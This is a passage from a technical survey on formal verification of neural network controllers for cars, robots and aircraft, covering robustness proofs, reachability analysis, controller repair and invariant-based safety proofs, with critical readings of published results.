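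The shape of the set is also a problem, because a region defined by a list of linear inequalities contains the midpoint between any two of its members. For example, the average of an image of a white road bending right across black ground and its negative, a black road on white ground, is a uniform grey image with no road in it. Any such region that contains both road images must therefore also contain the grey one. Splitting the set into many small regions would avoid this, but nobody knows how to list them.

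In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues discuss the property that a network should never suggest steering strongly to the left when the road in the image bends strongly to the right. They consider it practically impossible to express the road's bend as constraints on pixels. If the solver is instead allowed to consider every possible image, it returns counterexamples without any texture, which experts reject as unlike anything a camera would see.

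Researchers have therefore replaced "every image in which the waypoint is on the right" with sets of images that a solver can handle.

### Small changes to a recorded image

The most common substitute is local robustness, in which the original input is a recorded image and each pixel can change by at most ε. This assumes that the images of interest are within ε of a recorded one at every pixel.

In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues tested a Boeing network that sorts obstacles into vehicles, people and unknown objects. The network has about 100,000 units, and each colour image has 195,075 input values. They chose 20 correctly classified images and ran Venus, a solver based on mixed-integer programming, with a two-hour limit for each query.

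- With ε = 0.0001, Venus proved all 20 images robust, in 42 minutes on average.
- With ε = 0.001, it proved six, found counterexamples for two and timed out on 12.
- With ε = 0.01, it proved none, found ten counterexamples and timed out on ten.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004. The successful proofs cover changes of up to 0.001, so the only image they then cover that an 8-bit camera could record is the original.

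Much of the difficulty comes from the number of inputs. In the same study, Kouvaros and colleagues checked a network that decides whether an aircraft should abandon a landing because another vehicle might be in the way. It has two layers of 128 units and eight inputs, which give the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and the other vehicle. Venus settled every query in under a second. For 50 situations without a collision, the network never wrongly called off the landing, even with the largest input changes tested. For 50 situations that led to a collision, it still predicted the collision in 48 cases with small changes and in 45 with the largest. Some of these failures may be correct predictions, because a large enough change to an input, such as the other vehicle's speed, can turn a collision into a safe landing.

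### Changes in brightness and contrast

An engineer can instead allow only changes that have a physical meaning. Stronger light, for example, adds roughly the same amount to every pixel. Only one number then varies, so the region is a line through image space rather than a box with thousands of dimensions.

In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues applied this to another Boeing network, which finds 16 points on a runway, such as its corners, in a 112-by-112-pixel image. A separate geometric program uses the points to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation during landing. The network has 75 layers and about two million parameters. The property required that no point move by even one pixel. They used 20 images and a limit of three hours per query.

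| Change | Largest size | Proven | Counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.0005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Separate noise in every pixel | 0.00000001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate noise in every pixel | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

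For changes in contrast, the size presumably means how far the multiplier is from 1, because the published range is centred on zero and a multiplier near zero would turn the image almost black.

On a scale from 0 to 1, a brightness change of 0.05 is about 13 levels of an 8-bit image, so here the proofs cover changes that a camera would register. Each proof also holds for the position estimate, because the geometric program receives the same input when the points are identical. However, each proof covers only one runway image and only uniform changes in light, which excludes a shadow across half the runway.

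The counterexamples are harder to interpret. They often look identical to the original image, but a violation may be one point moving by one pixel, and the study does not calculate how far that would shift the position estimate.

Kouvaros and colleagues also limited the noise to small areas around the runway points, to mimic dirt or glare hiding part of the scene. With noise of up to 0.01, they proved the property for all images when the areas had size 2 and for none at size 64.

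### A navigation network that the tools could not verify

Bukhari and colleagues at Maynooth University set out to build a verified network from the beginning. They used a JetBot, a small robot with a camera, on a track of Lego road plates. They took 385 images, marked the centre of the path in each, and trained a network with about 234,000 parameters to find it. They kept the network small and reduced the images to 112 by 112 greyscale pixels to make verification easier.

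They trained it in two ways, once on the images alone and once with an extra penalty for violating local robustness. The penalty made the network satisfy the property much more often on test images, but it could not guarantee the property, so they turned to verification tools. In 2024 they reported these outcomes:

| Tool | Outcome |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Needed modification for a network with numeric outputs |
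| Reluplex and BaB | Rejected the network as unsupported |
| ERAN | "Unknown" |
| nnenum | Stopped with an unspecified error |
| NNV | Gave bounds too wide to be useful |

With pixel changes of up to 0.001, NNV bounded the horizontal position of the path's centre between 9 and 107 in an image 112 pixels wide. With changes of up to 0.01, the range was 1 to 112, the entire width of the image. The extra penalty in training did not narrow the bounds. Bukhari and colleagues take the wide bounds as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, but NNV's approximations could equally produce wide bounds for a stable network. Searching for actual images that move the output that far would help distinguish the two explanations.

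Bukhari and colleagues attribute the rejections by Reluplex and BaB to the max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of four neighbouring values, and the last layer, which applies tanh. Engineers can remove both without changing what the property means. The larger of two values a and b is a + ReLU(b − a), so three ReLUs can find the largest value in each group of four. For this network, that adds about 11,800 ReLUs to the existing 16,000 or so.

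The tanh is even easier to handle because it always rises with its input. A limit on its output therefore corresponds to a limit on its input, and the query can apply to the value just before the tanh. Kouvaros and colleagues handled the sigmoid at the end of the landing network this way because Venus did not support it. These changes would have made the network compatible with more tools, though it might still have been too large for them to finish verifying.

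Installation was also an obstacle. Marabou accepted max-pooling layers when Amir and colleagues used it, but Bukhari and colleagues could not get it to run through DNNV, a program meant to give many verifiers a common interface. DNNV required outdated versions of Python packages.

### Calculating the image from the vehicle's position

If engineers know the scene exactly, they can calculate the camera's image from each position. They can then define the input region as a set of positions and once again express "the waypoint is on the right" as a formula. Sun and colleagues had earlier modelled a robot's lidar readings from its position, and Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, did the same for the images from a camera on an aircraft approaching a runway.

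The camera model reduces the scene to the two long edges of the runway and produces an image of 16 by 16 pixels, each black or white. A pixel is set to 1 if a runway edge crosses one of its four sides. The model was rewritten as a ReLU network with hand-calculated weights and placed in front of the controller, so that a solver could treat the two as one network.

Perspective is the difficult part because it requires dividing by distance, which a ReLU network cannot do exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway edge appear in the image. In these coordinates, testing whether lines cross requires only adding numbers and comparing their signs. A ReLU network can compare the signs of two numbers a and b because |a + b| − |a| − |b| is zero when the signs match, and |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The test takes 68 ReLUs per pixel, or 17,408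 for each runway edge.

They state that this network produces the same images as the camera model, but as described it cannot do so exactly, because pixels in the camera model jump from 0 to 1 and a ReLU network's output is continuous. The proof therefore covers a version of the camera whose pixels pass through intermediate values.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry then divided the coordinates into 4,096 boxes. For each box, the solver had to show that the controller's command always stayed within a set limit of its command at the box's centre. A separate analysis of the aircraft's motion had established that, within this limit, the aircraft would not reach a specified unsafe state in 20 steps. The solver took an average of 76 seconds per box, or about 86 hours in total. They report that the controller is safe.

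The result is narrow. It covers only twenty steps, or two seconds of flight, and the limit on the command was 1.1 radians (63°) per second, which allows very rough flying. The model includes only the runway edges and no image noise. The controller changes only the aircraft's pitch, with its course fixed towards the runway, so the experiment does not test left or right turns.

In *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues work with general three-dimensional scenes built from coloured triangles, as in a computer game. Their vehicle's network takes a camera image and chooses a direction, such as left, straight on or right. An earlier method divided space into regions within which the camera records the same image from every position, so one run of the network gives the decision for a whole region. This works for any kind of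 network, but in a detailed scene almost every small movement changes the image, which creates too many regions to compute.

Habeeb and colleagues replaced these regions with interval images, which store a lowest and highest colour value for each pixel. One interval image covers everything the camera could record from a block of positions. Bound propagation gives the directions the network might output, and the vehicle's motion gives the blocks the vehicle might reach next. If a possible path hits an object, the program divides the starting block and repeats the check, because the collision may result only from loose bounds. They report that this works in scenes with tens of thousands of edges.

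A proof of this kind covers every path from a starting block to the target, far more than small changes to one image. It applies to the computer model of the scene, so it doesn't hold with a parked car or a different sun angle unless the model includes them. The camera also always points in the same direction because the vehicle can move sideways but not rotate, whereas a real car's view turns whenever it steers.

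### Checking only the last layers

Cheng and colleagues applied a different method to a network developed by Audi, which takes a camera image and outputs the car's next waypoint and orientation. By its later layers, the network has reduced millions of pixels to a small set of values that matter for its output. In place of the missing formula, the researchers trained a second, small network to determine from those values whether the road bends to the right.

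The solver then leaves out the image and all the early layers. It searches for values in the later layer that make the small network output "right bend" while the main network steers far left. If there are none, and the small network detects every right bend, then no image of a right bend can make the main network steer far left.

Allowing any values in that layer would make the analysis too pessimistic. Cheng and colleagues therefore restricted each value to the range it took in the training data, which came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway in different weather and lanes. These ranges alone were often too loose, so the team sometimes also limited the difference between neighbouring values. The proof holds only while the layer's values stay within these limits as the car drives, which a runtime monitor has to check.

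Under these conditions, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. This is the closest any of these camera studies comes to proving that a network does not steer the wrong way. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight in a right bend, and they suspect the network itself is the reason.

The small network's mistakes weaken the proof. Cheng and colleagues define γ as the probability that an image shows a right bend and the small network misses it, and they put the guarantee at 1 − γ. This guarantee can sound more reassuring than it should, because γ is a share of all images. If one image in ten shows a right bend and the small network misses a tenth of those, the guarantee is 99%, but the proof does not cover a tenth of the right-bend images.

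The method also fails for some properties. A small network trained to detect vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. The Audi network had probably discarded that information before the later layers, because choosing a waypoint did not require it. A property such as "never steer left when a car is on the left" is then impossible to check in those layers, even though it may matter more for safety than a property about the bend in the road.

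## From a single decision to a whole journey

A wrong turn does not always end in an accident. At 200 m/s, an aircraft that turns at 3° per second (a strong turn in ACAS Xu) follows a circle with a radius of about 3,820 m. After t seconds, its sideways distance in metres from its original line is

3,820 × (1 − cos(3° × t))

A strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by about 5 m after one second and about 130 m after five. Suppose another aircraft flies alongside, 100 m to the left, and the controller wrongly commands a strong left turn. If it commands a strong right turn a second later, the two aircraft are parallel again after two seconds and about 10 m closer than before. If it keeps commanding the left turn, the aircraft reaches the other's track in about 4.4 seconds. As with the toy controller, the open-loop counterexample is the same in both cases.

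Conversely, a series of decisions that each look acceptable can end badly, as with the endless left and right turns that Amir and colleagues found in their robot. A collision can happen the same way. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. If an obstacle is 50 m ahead, holding that speed for one more second causes no collision, but it leaves the car 30 m from the obstacle, too close to stop. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) call the states from which an accident is unavoidable the "losing set". A query about single decisions misses this danger unless someone has first worked out the losing set and written it into the property.

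### How a set of states moves

A simulation follows one vehicle from one starting state. Reachability analysis follows every vehicle that could start in a given set, using the same steps over and over:

1. Take the set of states the vehicle may be in, such as a range of positions, headings and speeds.
2. Work out which sensor readings these states can produce, and use bound propagation or a similar method to limit the network's commands.
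3. Put the states and commands into the vehicle's equations of motion to get a set that contains every possible next state.
4. Check whether this set touches an obstacle or another forbidden region.
5. Repeat from step 1 with the new set.

The result is a series of reachable sets. Exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so programs use simpler shapes that contain them, which is called over-approximation. If none of these larger sets touches an obstacle, no vehicle in the model can hit one during the period analysed. If one does, the analysis is inconclusive, because the overlap may lie in the part that no vehicle reaches.

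The toy controller from the first section shows how quickly this surplus can grow. At one command per second, the waypoint's next bearing is its current bearing minus the turn rate. Suppose the waypoint starts between 40° and 50° to the right. Over this range, the turn rate lies between −3.6° and 5° per second. Subtracting the largest turn rate from the smallest bearing gives 35°, and subtracting the smallest turn rate from the largest bearing gives 53.6°.

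No vehicle reaches 53.6°, because that would require a bearing of 50° and a left turn that the network commands only at 44°. The calculation ignores how the command depends on the bearing, which is the dependency problem described earlier. Each further step starts from the enlarged range.

| Seconds | True range of bearings | Computed range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40° to 50° | 40° to 50° |
| 1 | 36° to 47.6° | 35° to 53.6° |
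| 2 | 32.4° to 47.6° | 29.6° to 57.2° |
| 4 | 26.2° to 47.6° | 17.8° to 64.4° |
| 6 | 21.3° to 47.6° | 4.6° to 71.6° |
| 7 | 19.1° to 47.6° | −2.6° to 75.2° |

After seven seconds, the computed range includes negative bearings, which would mean the vehicle had turned past the waypoint. No vehicle in the starting set ever does this, but the analysis can rule out overshooting only for the first six seconds.

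### What precision costs

One remedy is to divide the starting set. If we split the range from 40° to 50° at 42°, 44° and 46° and calculate each piece separately, the four results together cover 35.8° to 49.6° after one second. This is much closer to the true range, but it takes four calculations instead of one. The number of calculations rises steeply with the number of state variables. Splitting each variable's range into ten parts gives 10,000 pieces for a vehicle with four state variables and a trillion for one with twelve. The pieces also grow as they move, so the program may have to split them again.

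Boxes cause another kind of error when the set rotates. If a square turns by 10°, the smallest upright box around it has sides about 1.16 times as long. Suppose a program replaces the square with this box at every step. After a full circle of 36 steps, the box's sides are about 200 times as long as the original square's, although the true set is back to its original size and position. This growth is called wrapping error. Shapes with slanted sides reduce it but take more computation.

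The set of possible situations can also split when a controller chooses among manoeuvres. In ACAS Xu, each advisory moves the aircraft differently and helps determine which of the 45 networks is used for the next decision. If the current set crosses a decision boundary, the program has to follow several advisories. With five possible advisories, there can be 25 sequences after two decisions and almost ten million after ten.

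Merging the branches keeps their number down but can create false alarms. Suppose an intruder is straight ahead, and some aircraft in the set turn strongly left while the rest turn strongly right. After five seconds at 200 m/s, the two groups are about 130 m to either side of the original line. Both may miss the intruder, but a single box around the two groups also covers the space between them, where the intruder is. Closed-loop studies of the ACAS Xu networks, such as the air-to-air evaluation by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, have to deal with this branching. The effort is worthwhile because a closed-loop analysis can show whether a warning comes early enough, which the proof of property 3 does not show.

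### Bringing the sensor into the loop

The ACAS Xu networks receive distances and angles that follow directly from the positions of the two aircraft. Verifying a robot that steers by lidar also requires a model of the lidar readings at every position. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) presents such a model for a robot moving among straight-edged obstacles.

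The method divides the floor into regions within which each laser beam always hits the same edge. Inside a region, the readings are a linear function of the robot's position plus a constant. The robot's equations of motion are also linear and the network uses ReLUs, so a solver can handle all three together. For each pair of regions, the solver determines whether the controller can take the robot from one to the other in a single step. The program then marks the regions that contain obstacles as unsafe, and keeps marking any region from which the robot could enter an unsafe one until there are none left to mark. A robot that starts in one of the remaining regions can never hit an obstacle, however long it runs.

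The number of regions is the main difficulty. With obstacles that have 12 corners in total, 8 laser beams produce 137 regions and 298 beams produce 142,487. Finding the regions takes less than a minute and a half even in the larger case, but analysing the network in all of them takes much longer. For a network with two layers of 40 ReLUs, Sun and colleagues needed between 54 and 216 seconds per region to find which combinations of active and inactive units were possible. At the average of about two minutes per region, analysing all 142,487 would take around 200 days on one computer.

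Most of the checks on whether the robot can move between two regions took less than 20 seconds with this preparation, and almost all of them exceeded the one-hour limit without it. But the number of pairs to check grows with the square of the number of regions, although Sun and colleagues reduce it by first checking groups of regions together. They report times for each stage but no completed safe set for a whole floor. Their method also requires the lidar to face in a constant direction, as it could on a drone that flies sideways without rotating, whereas a car's lidar turns with the car.

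Another option is to replace the difficult parts with approximations that are easier to analyse. In *Case Study*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues did this for an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and has to avoid obstacles. Its controller has two layers of 32 ReLUs and receives the distance to the obstacle and how close the vehicle would come to it on its current course. They trained one extra network to stand in for the sonar and another for a complicated function that converts the controller's outputs into commands. They also replaced the vehicle's equations of motion with an eight-variable linear model fitted to simulator data.

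The program computes the exact output set of each network. Every ReLU that is active for some inputs and inactive for others splits the set in two, so the number of pieces soon becomes unmanageable. After each one-second step, the program therefore encloses all the pieces in a single larger set and continues with that.

The vehicle had to stay more than 2 m from the centre of an obstacle with sides of 1 m. In three scenarios, the analysis showed that it did. In one of these, the vehicle started out heading straight for the obstacle, and the analysis covered 30 seconds, until the vehicle had passed it. In the remaining scenario, the vehicle started within 17 m of the obstacle, and the reachable set touched the forbidden circle after 11 seconds. The researchers call this result inconclusive because the sets are over-approximations.

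These proofs cover little more than a single starting state, since each of the eight variables could vary by only 0.0001 in either direction. They also apply to the substitute model, whose position differed from the simulator's by about 0.6 m on average in a test run. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues consider this small for a vehicle 2 m long that travels at 1.5 m/s, but the safety limit of 2 m leaves a margin of only 0.3 m, because half the vehicle's length plus half the obstacle's diagonal is about 1.7 m. The difference hardly matters in the scenario where the vehicle stays at least 12 m away, but a proof that the substitute model stays just over 2 m away would not guarantee that the simulated vehicle avoids the obstacle.

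### A racing car in a model and in a corridor

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) verified neural controllers for a small racing car and then drove the car with the same networks, so the proofs can be compared with physical results.

The car drives through corridors with right-angled bends to the right, at up to about 2.4 m/s. Its network receives lidar distances ten times a second and sets the steering angle between 15° left and 15° right. The car starts in a strip 20 cm wide in the middle of the corridor and drives for seven seconds, which takes it round one bend. The property to be verified is that it never comes within 0.3 m of a wall. A tool called Verisig converts the network, which uses tanh units, into equations of the same type as those for the car's motion, and analyses the two sets together.

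The full lidar scan has 1,081 beams, but most of the networks used only 21. Ivanov and colleagues trained 12 such networks, six with the DDPG algorithm and six with its successor, TD3. Verisig verified two of the DDPG networks and five of the TD3 networks. It nearly verified one of two networks with 41 beams, leaving two of the 100 pieces of the starting strip unfinished after 24 hours. It verified neither of the two networks with 61 beams.

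Verification required cutting the starting strip into 40 pieces for each of the five TD3 networks and 100 for each of the two DDPG networks. Each piece took between one and two and a half hours on average, so every verified network needed about 42 to 115 hours of processor time for seven seconds of driving. The pieces are independent, so a computer with many processors can work on many of them at once. For the network with 41 beams, the completed pieces took more than 13 days of processor time in total.

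The network accounted for only about a tenth of this time, so a faster solver for networks would have helped very little. Analyzing the model of the car and its lidar took most of the time. When the car's position is uncertain near a bend, a beam may hit one wall or another, and the program has to follow each possibility separately. Beams nearly parallel to a wall are also difficult, because a tiny change in heading changes the measured distance a lot.

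Ivanov and colleagues then tested the 12 networks on the car in a corridor with the same dimensions as the model. Each network drove the car ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the corridor unchanged. The table groups the results by training algorithm and by whether Verisig had verified the network.

| Networks | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, corridor unchanged |
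|---|---|---|
| TD3, verified (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, not verified (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| DDPG, verified (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, not verified (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

One verified network crashed in all ten runs in the unchanged corridor. The proof assumed that every lidar beam returns the true distance to a wall, so these crashes do not contradict it. In the real corridor, shiny surfaces deflected some beams, and the lidar readings then showed open space where there was a wall. The researchers reproduced the effect in simulation by removing five beams near the bend. Two of the DDPG networks stayed safe in 24% and 51% of the simulated runs, compared with 75% and 83% for two of the TD3 networks. The researchers tried to train a network to cope with such faults but did not succeed.

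With the surfaces covered, the verified networks avoided a crash in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and the others in 45 of 50 (90%). The lidar model was evidently accurate enough in that corridor, but verification did not predict which networks would drive more safely. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe driving when the surfaces are covered, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. In the unchanged corridor, the training algorithm predicted safe driving much better than verification did.

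The size of the pieces may also indicate how robust a network is. The two verified DDPG networks needed smaller pieces than the TD3 networks because small differences in their starting position led to very different paths. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that such networks are less robust to input errors. This fits the crashes, but there were only two such networks and both were trained with DDPG, so the effect of this sensitivity can't be separated from that of the training algorithm.

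### Splitting in the middle of the journey

By 2026, researchers had begun to apply the branch-and-bound methods of open-loop solvers to whole journeys. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a program that writes all the steps of a journey as one large formula, with a copy of the network for each step. It can express limits on a later state in terms of the starting state, which preserves connections that a step-by-step calculation loses. In the toy example, if the waypoint's bearing is x, between 46° and 50°, the vehicle turns right at 0.1x, so the next bearing is exactly 0.9x. A program that keeps this formula gets a range of 41.4° to 45°, while one that combines the separate ranges for the bearing and the turn gets a wider range of 41° to 45.4°.

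This calculation takes a lot of computation, so CLIPPER first computes an ordinary box for each step and uses the combined formula only where the boxes fail to prove the property. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem, either on a unit of the network, as open-loop solvers do, or on a state variable at any point in the journey. For example, it can treat vehicles left of some line after 15 steps separately from those right of it. In two tests with the same number of pieces, splitting at intermediate steps made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set, but took 15% to 25% longer.

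Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 closed-loop verification competition. In four, the controllers do not meet the requirements. The table compares CLIPPER with CORA, the strongest existing tool in this test, on the other eight.

| Problem | State variables | Steps (simulated time) | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from a braking car | 6 | 50 (5 s) | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
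| Steadying a cart | 4 | 20 (20 s) | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Driving a simple car to a target | 4 | 50 (10 s) | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Controlling the orientation of a rigid body | 6 | 30 (3 s) | 3.5 s | Failed |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 (6 s) | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 (6 s) | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 (5 s) | Failed | Failed |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 (40 s) | Failed | Failed |

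The robot navigation problem most closely resembles the question of reaching a waypoint. The robot starts in a square with sides of 0.2 around the point (3, 3) and has to reach a square around (0, 0). An obstacle covering the area between 1 and 2 in both directions blocks the straight path. The property requires the robot to arrive without entering the obstacle, and CLIPPER proved this for both controllers.

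The two controllers have the same structure, but only one had adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its inputs. CLIPPER verified that controller about 8 times faster than the other, and CORA verified it about 36 times faster than the other. As with the racing car, how smoothly a network responds can matter more for verification than its size.

CORA is faster on the car and navigation problems, which Akinwande and colleagues attribute to wrapping error. CLIPPER stores each reachable set as an upright box, while CORA uses shapes with slanted sides that follow the set as the vehicle turns. CLIPPER makes up for the looser fit by splitting more often, which takes time. CORA has difficulty with larger systems, though, and neither tool could verify the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables. Both also failed on spacecraft docking, which has only four variables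 and linear equations of motion. Its starting region is 36 m wide in each direction, and the analysis has to cover all of it.

CLIPPER's proofs concern a vehicle that moves in discrete steps. For the navigation problem, the model keeps the robot's speed and heading constant for 0.2 seconds, then changes both instantly. A real robot changes both continuously, so its path differs slightly from the model's. The robot could also clip a corner of the obstacle between two steps without being inside the obstacle at either one. Ruling this out requires bounding the robot's states between steps as well as at each step.

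### Repairing a controller that fails

If the analysis fails, engineers can retrain the network, but retraining can introduce new faults, as Amir and colleagues saw with their robots. Kresse and colleagues developed ReachECO, a method that changes only selected decisions and also covers the states between steps.

They apply it to controllers made of small lookup tables, which can run directly as digital circuits. Such a controller divides the state space into a very large but finite number of cells and uses one fixed action in each. The analysis therefore doesn't have to bound the network's output, and an engineer can change the action in one cell without affecting any other. The published results do not show that the method works for an ordinary ReLU network, where changing a weight can affect the output over a wide region.

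ReachECO follows the reachable sets forward until one of them leads to an unsafe state. It then looks for another action at that step that avoids the unsafe state. If there is none, the mistake came earlier, so the program goes back one step and tries again. In the braking example, no action at 30 m prevents the collision, so the program would go back to 50 m and change the command there to braking. If repairs for different failures require different actions in the same cell, a constraint solver searches for a combination that satisfies all of them. The program then repeats the forward analysis with the repaired controller.

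Kresse and colleagues report three experiments:

- In cruise control, they repaired five controllers in an average of 19 seconds each, with full braking as the only alternative action. The repairs changed 12.6% of the cells on average. The analysis then reached a set that the vehicle never leaves, so the proof has no time limit.
- In spacecraft docking, they verified three controllers over more than 850 steps, which took between 15 and 65 minutes each. One needed no changes, one needed changes in five cells and the third in 3,309, which is less than 0.001% of all its cells.
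- In a car-steering task based on the robot navigation problem, the repair took 42 seconds and changed 39 cells.

The docking result covers a larger starting region than the competition problem on which CLIPPER and CORA failed. However, Kresse and colleagues trained their own controllers in a form that is easier to analyse, so the two results do not directly compare the verification methods.

The repairs did not lower rewards in the tasks for which Kresse and colleagues report them. In cruise control, the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, presumably because the original controllers lost reward through collisions. In docking, it stayed the same for two controllers and rose from 3.00 to 3.06 for the third, which had been unsafe in about a quarter of its simulated runs from the starting region. The repairs also changed the controllers much less than retraining did. When the team gave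 both methods the exact losing set for cruise control, ReachECO changed 8.2% of the cells, while further training of the same kind of controller changed 96.9%.

Finding the right step to repair can be slow. With a smaller starting region in cruise control and 11 alternative actions, the repair took 163 seconds when the program used no information about the losing set, 29 seconds when it recorded losing states as it found them, and 3 seconds when it had the exact losing set from the start. With the full starting region, some repairs required searching at least 11 steps ahead, and trying all 11 actions was no longer feasible, so the researchers restricted the search to full braking. Braking is an obvious choice in cruise control, but a vehicle among several obstacles may have no single action that is always safe.

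In the car-steering task, the original controller completed 1,000 simulated runs without reaching an unsafe state, yet the analysis found a possible collision after three steps. Some of the 39 changed cells lie in areas that the simulated runs almost never entered. Kresse and colleagues say the repair may have removed rare faults that the simulations missed, or may have changed harmless decisions that looked dangerous only because the reachable sets were too large.

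## Proofs without a time limit and the monitors built from them

Reachability analysis usually has to stop after a set time, which for the racing car was seven seconds of driving. A car's safety should not depend on how long the trip lasts. To remove the time limit, researchers use an argument that never calculates where the vehicle will be:

1. Find a set of states in which the vehicle is safe and from which it can always stay safe.
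2. Work out which actions keep the vehicle in that set, and prove that they do. These actions form the control envelope.
3. Check that the network chooses only actions in the envelope.

Such a set is an invariant: a vehicle that starts inside it and uses only the permitted actions never leaves it.

### The argument for a braking car

Take a car driving straight towards a wall. It is p metres away, its speed is v metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s². Once per second, the controller chooses an acceleration a, which is negative for braking. Stopping takes v²/10 metres, so the proposed invariant contains every state in which the car still has room to stop:

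p ≥ v²/10

For speeds of 5 m/s or more, the envelope contains every acceleration from −5 upwards that leaves the car with room to stop one second later:

p − v − a/2 ≥ (v + a)²/10

At lower speeds the car may stop within the second, which needs a separate condition. The proof takes four steps:

1. No state in the set is a collision, because p is never negative there.
2. Full braking is always permitted. It reduces the distance to the wall and the stopping distance by the same amount, so the car still has room to stop.
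3. Under any other permitted acceleration, the margin p − v²/10 never grows during the second. If it is not negative at the end, it was not negative earlier.
4. The car therefore ends every second inside the set, and the same reasoning applies to the next second. By induction, it never hits the wall.

At 20 m/s and 60 m from the wall, the car may hold its speed for another second, because it will then have 40 m left and need 40 m to stop. At 50 m, it has to brake at about 2.35 m/s² or harder.

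The solver checks whether any p and v inside the invariant make the network choose an acceleration outside the envelope. This open-loop query covers only a single decision, but because the inequalities already account for the car's motion, UNSAT now means that the car never hits the wall, however long it drives.

Finding a good set is the difficult part. The set of all stationary cars is also an invariant if the only permitted action is to stay put, but a controller that obeyed it could never move the car. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) therefore recommends making the envelope as wide as a proof allows.

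### Checking only the critical states

In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues applied this argument to a simplified encounter between two aircraft. The aircraft fly towards each other at the same constant horizontal speed and can change only their vertical acceleration. The intruder tries to hit the other aircraft, which is controlled by a network meant to avoid a collision while changing altitude as little as possible. The network-controlled aircraft's maximum vertical acceleration is a third higher than the intruder's.

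The researchers divided the states of this game into four kinds:

- Safeable: whatever the aircraft does now, it can still avoid the intruder from the next step on.
- Critical: it can still avoid the intruder, but only if it chooses a suitable action now.
- Unsafe: no action now guarantees that it can avoid the intruder.
- Fail: a collision is unavoidable or already happening.

The safeable and critical states together form the invariant. An aircraft can leave the invariant only by taking a wrong action in a critical state, so the solver needs to check only those states.

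In a critical state, the relative acceleration must be high enough for one aircraft to pass safely above the other, or low enough for it to pass below. Both limits are curved functions of the state, which would slow the solver down. Genin and colleagues divided the state space into small cells and replaced each limit with a conservative constant in each cell. They then used Lantern to pass the network to Z3. The network has two hidden layers of 16 units, and each unit clips its input to between −1 and 1. This clipping is piecewise linear, so Z3 can treat it much like a ReLU.

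The grid had 23.2 million cells, covering relative altitude, relative vertical speed and the time until the aircraft come into horizontal conflict. Of these, 185,000 (0.8%) were critical. Z3 proved the network safe in 21,400 critical cells, or about 12%. Over 90% of the remaining critical cells contained a counterexample, so the cautious limits can explain at most a tenth of the failures.

Genin and colleagues also report, however, that only 9.9% of randomly sampled scenarios ever entered a critical cell. If the other 90.1% began in safeable states, no decision by the network could have caused a collision in them. A scenario that does enter a critical cell may still avoid a collision, because the cell may be one of those proven safe, the network may make the bad decision in only part of it, or the intruder may not move in a way that turns that decision into a collision.

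The network's choices in those cells still matter, even though only 9.9% of the scenarios reach them, because a collision-avoidance system exists for the encounters in which its decision affects the outcome. The share also depends on the mix of scenarios, and an intruder that deliberately steered towards critical states would reach them more often. The figure better supports adding a backup controller that acts only in critical states, since it would stay inactive in about nine out of ten of these scenarios.

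### From a proof in logic to a query about the network

For realistic vehicles, the invariant argument is too long to check reliably by hand. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for such proofs, and KeYmaera X is a program that checks them. In this logic, the claim about the braking car looks like this, with B for the braking power:

p ≥ v²/(2B) → [(ctrl; plant)*] p ≥ 0

Here "ctrl" picks any acceleration in the envelope, and "plant" moves the car according to its equations of motion for at most T seconds. The star repeats the two any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". B and T stay symbols, so one proof covers all brakes and reaction times. KeYmaera X automates much of the routine proof work, but people usually have to supply the invariant.

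The proof covers every controller that stays within the envelope, but it does not show that a particular network does so. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, close this gap with a method called VerSAILLE. It uses ModelPlex, a tool that turns "ctrl" into a formula comparing the values before and after a decision. If the formula holds, the decision lies in the envelope. The query then has two parts:

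the state is in the invariant, and the network's output violates the formula

Teuber and colleagues prove that if a sound solver returns UNSAT, the original claim remains true with the network in place of "ctrl".

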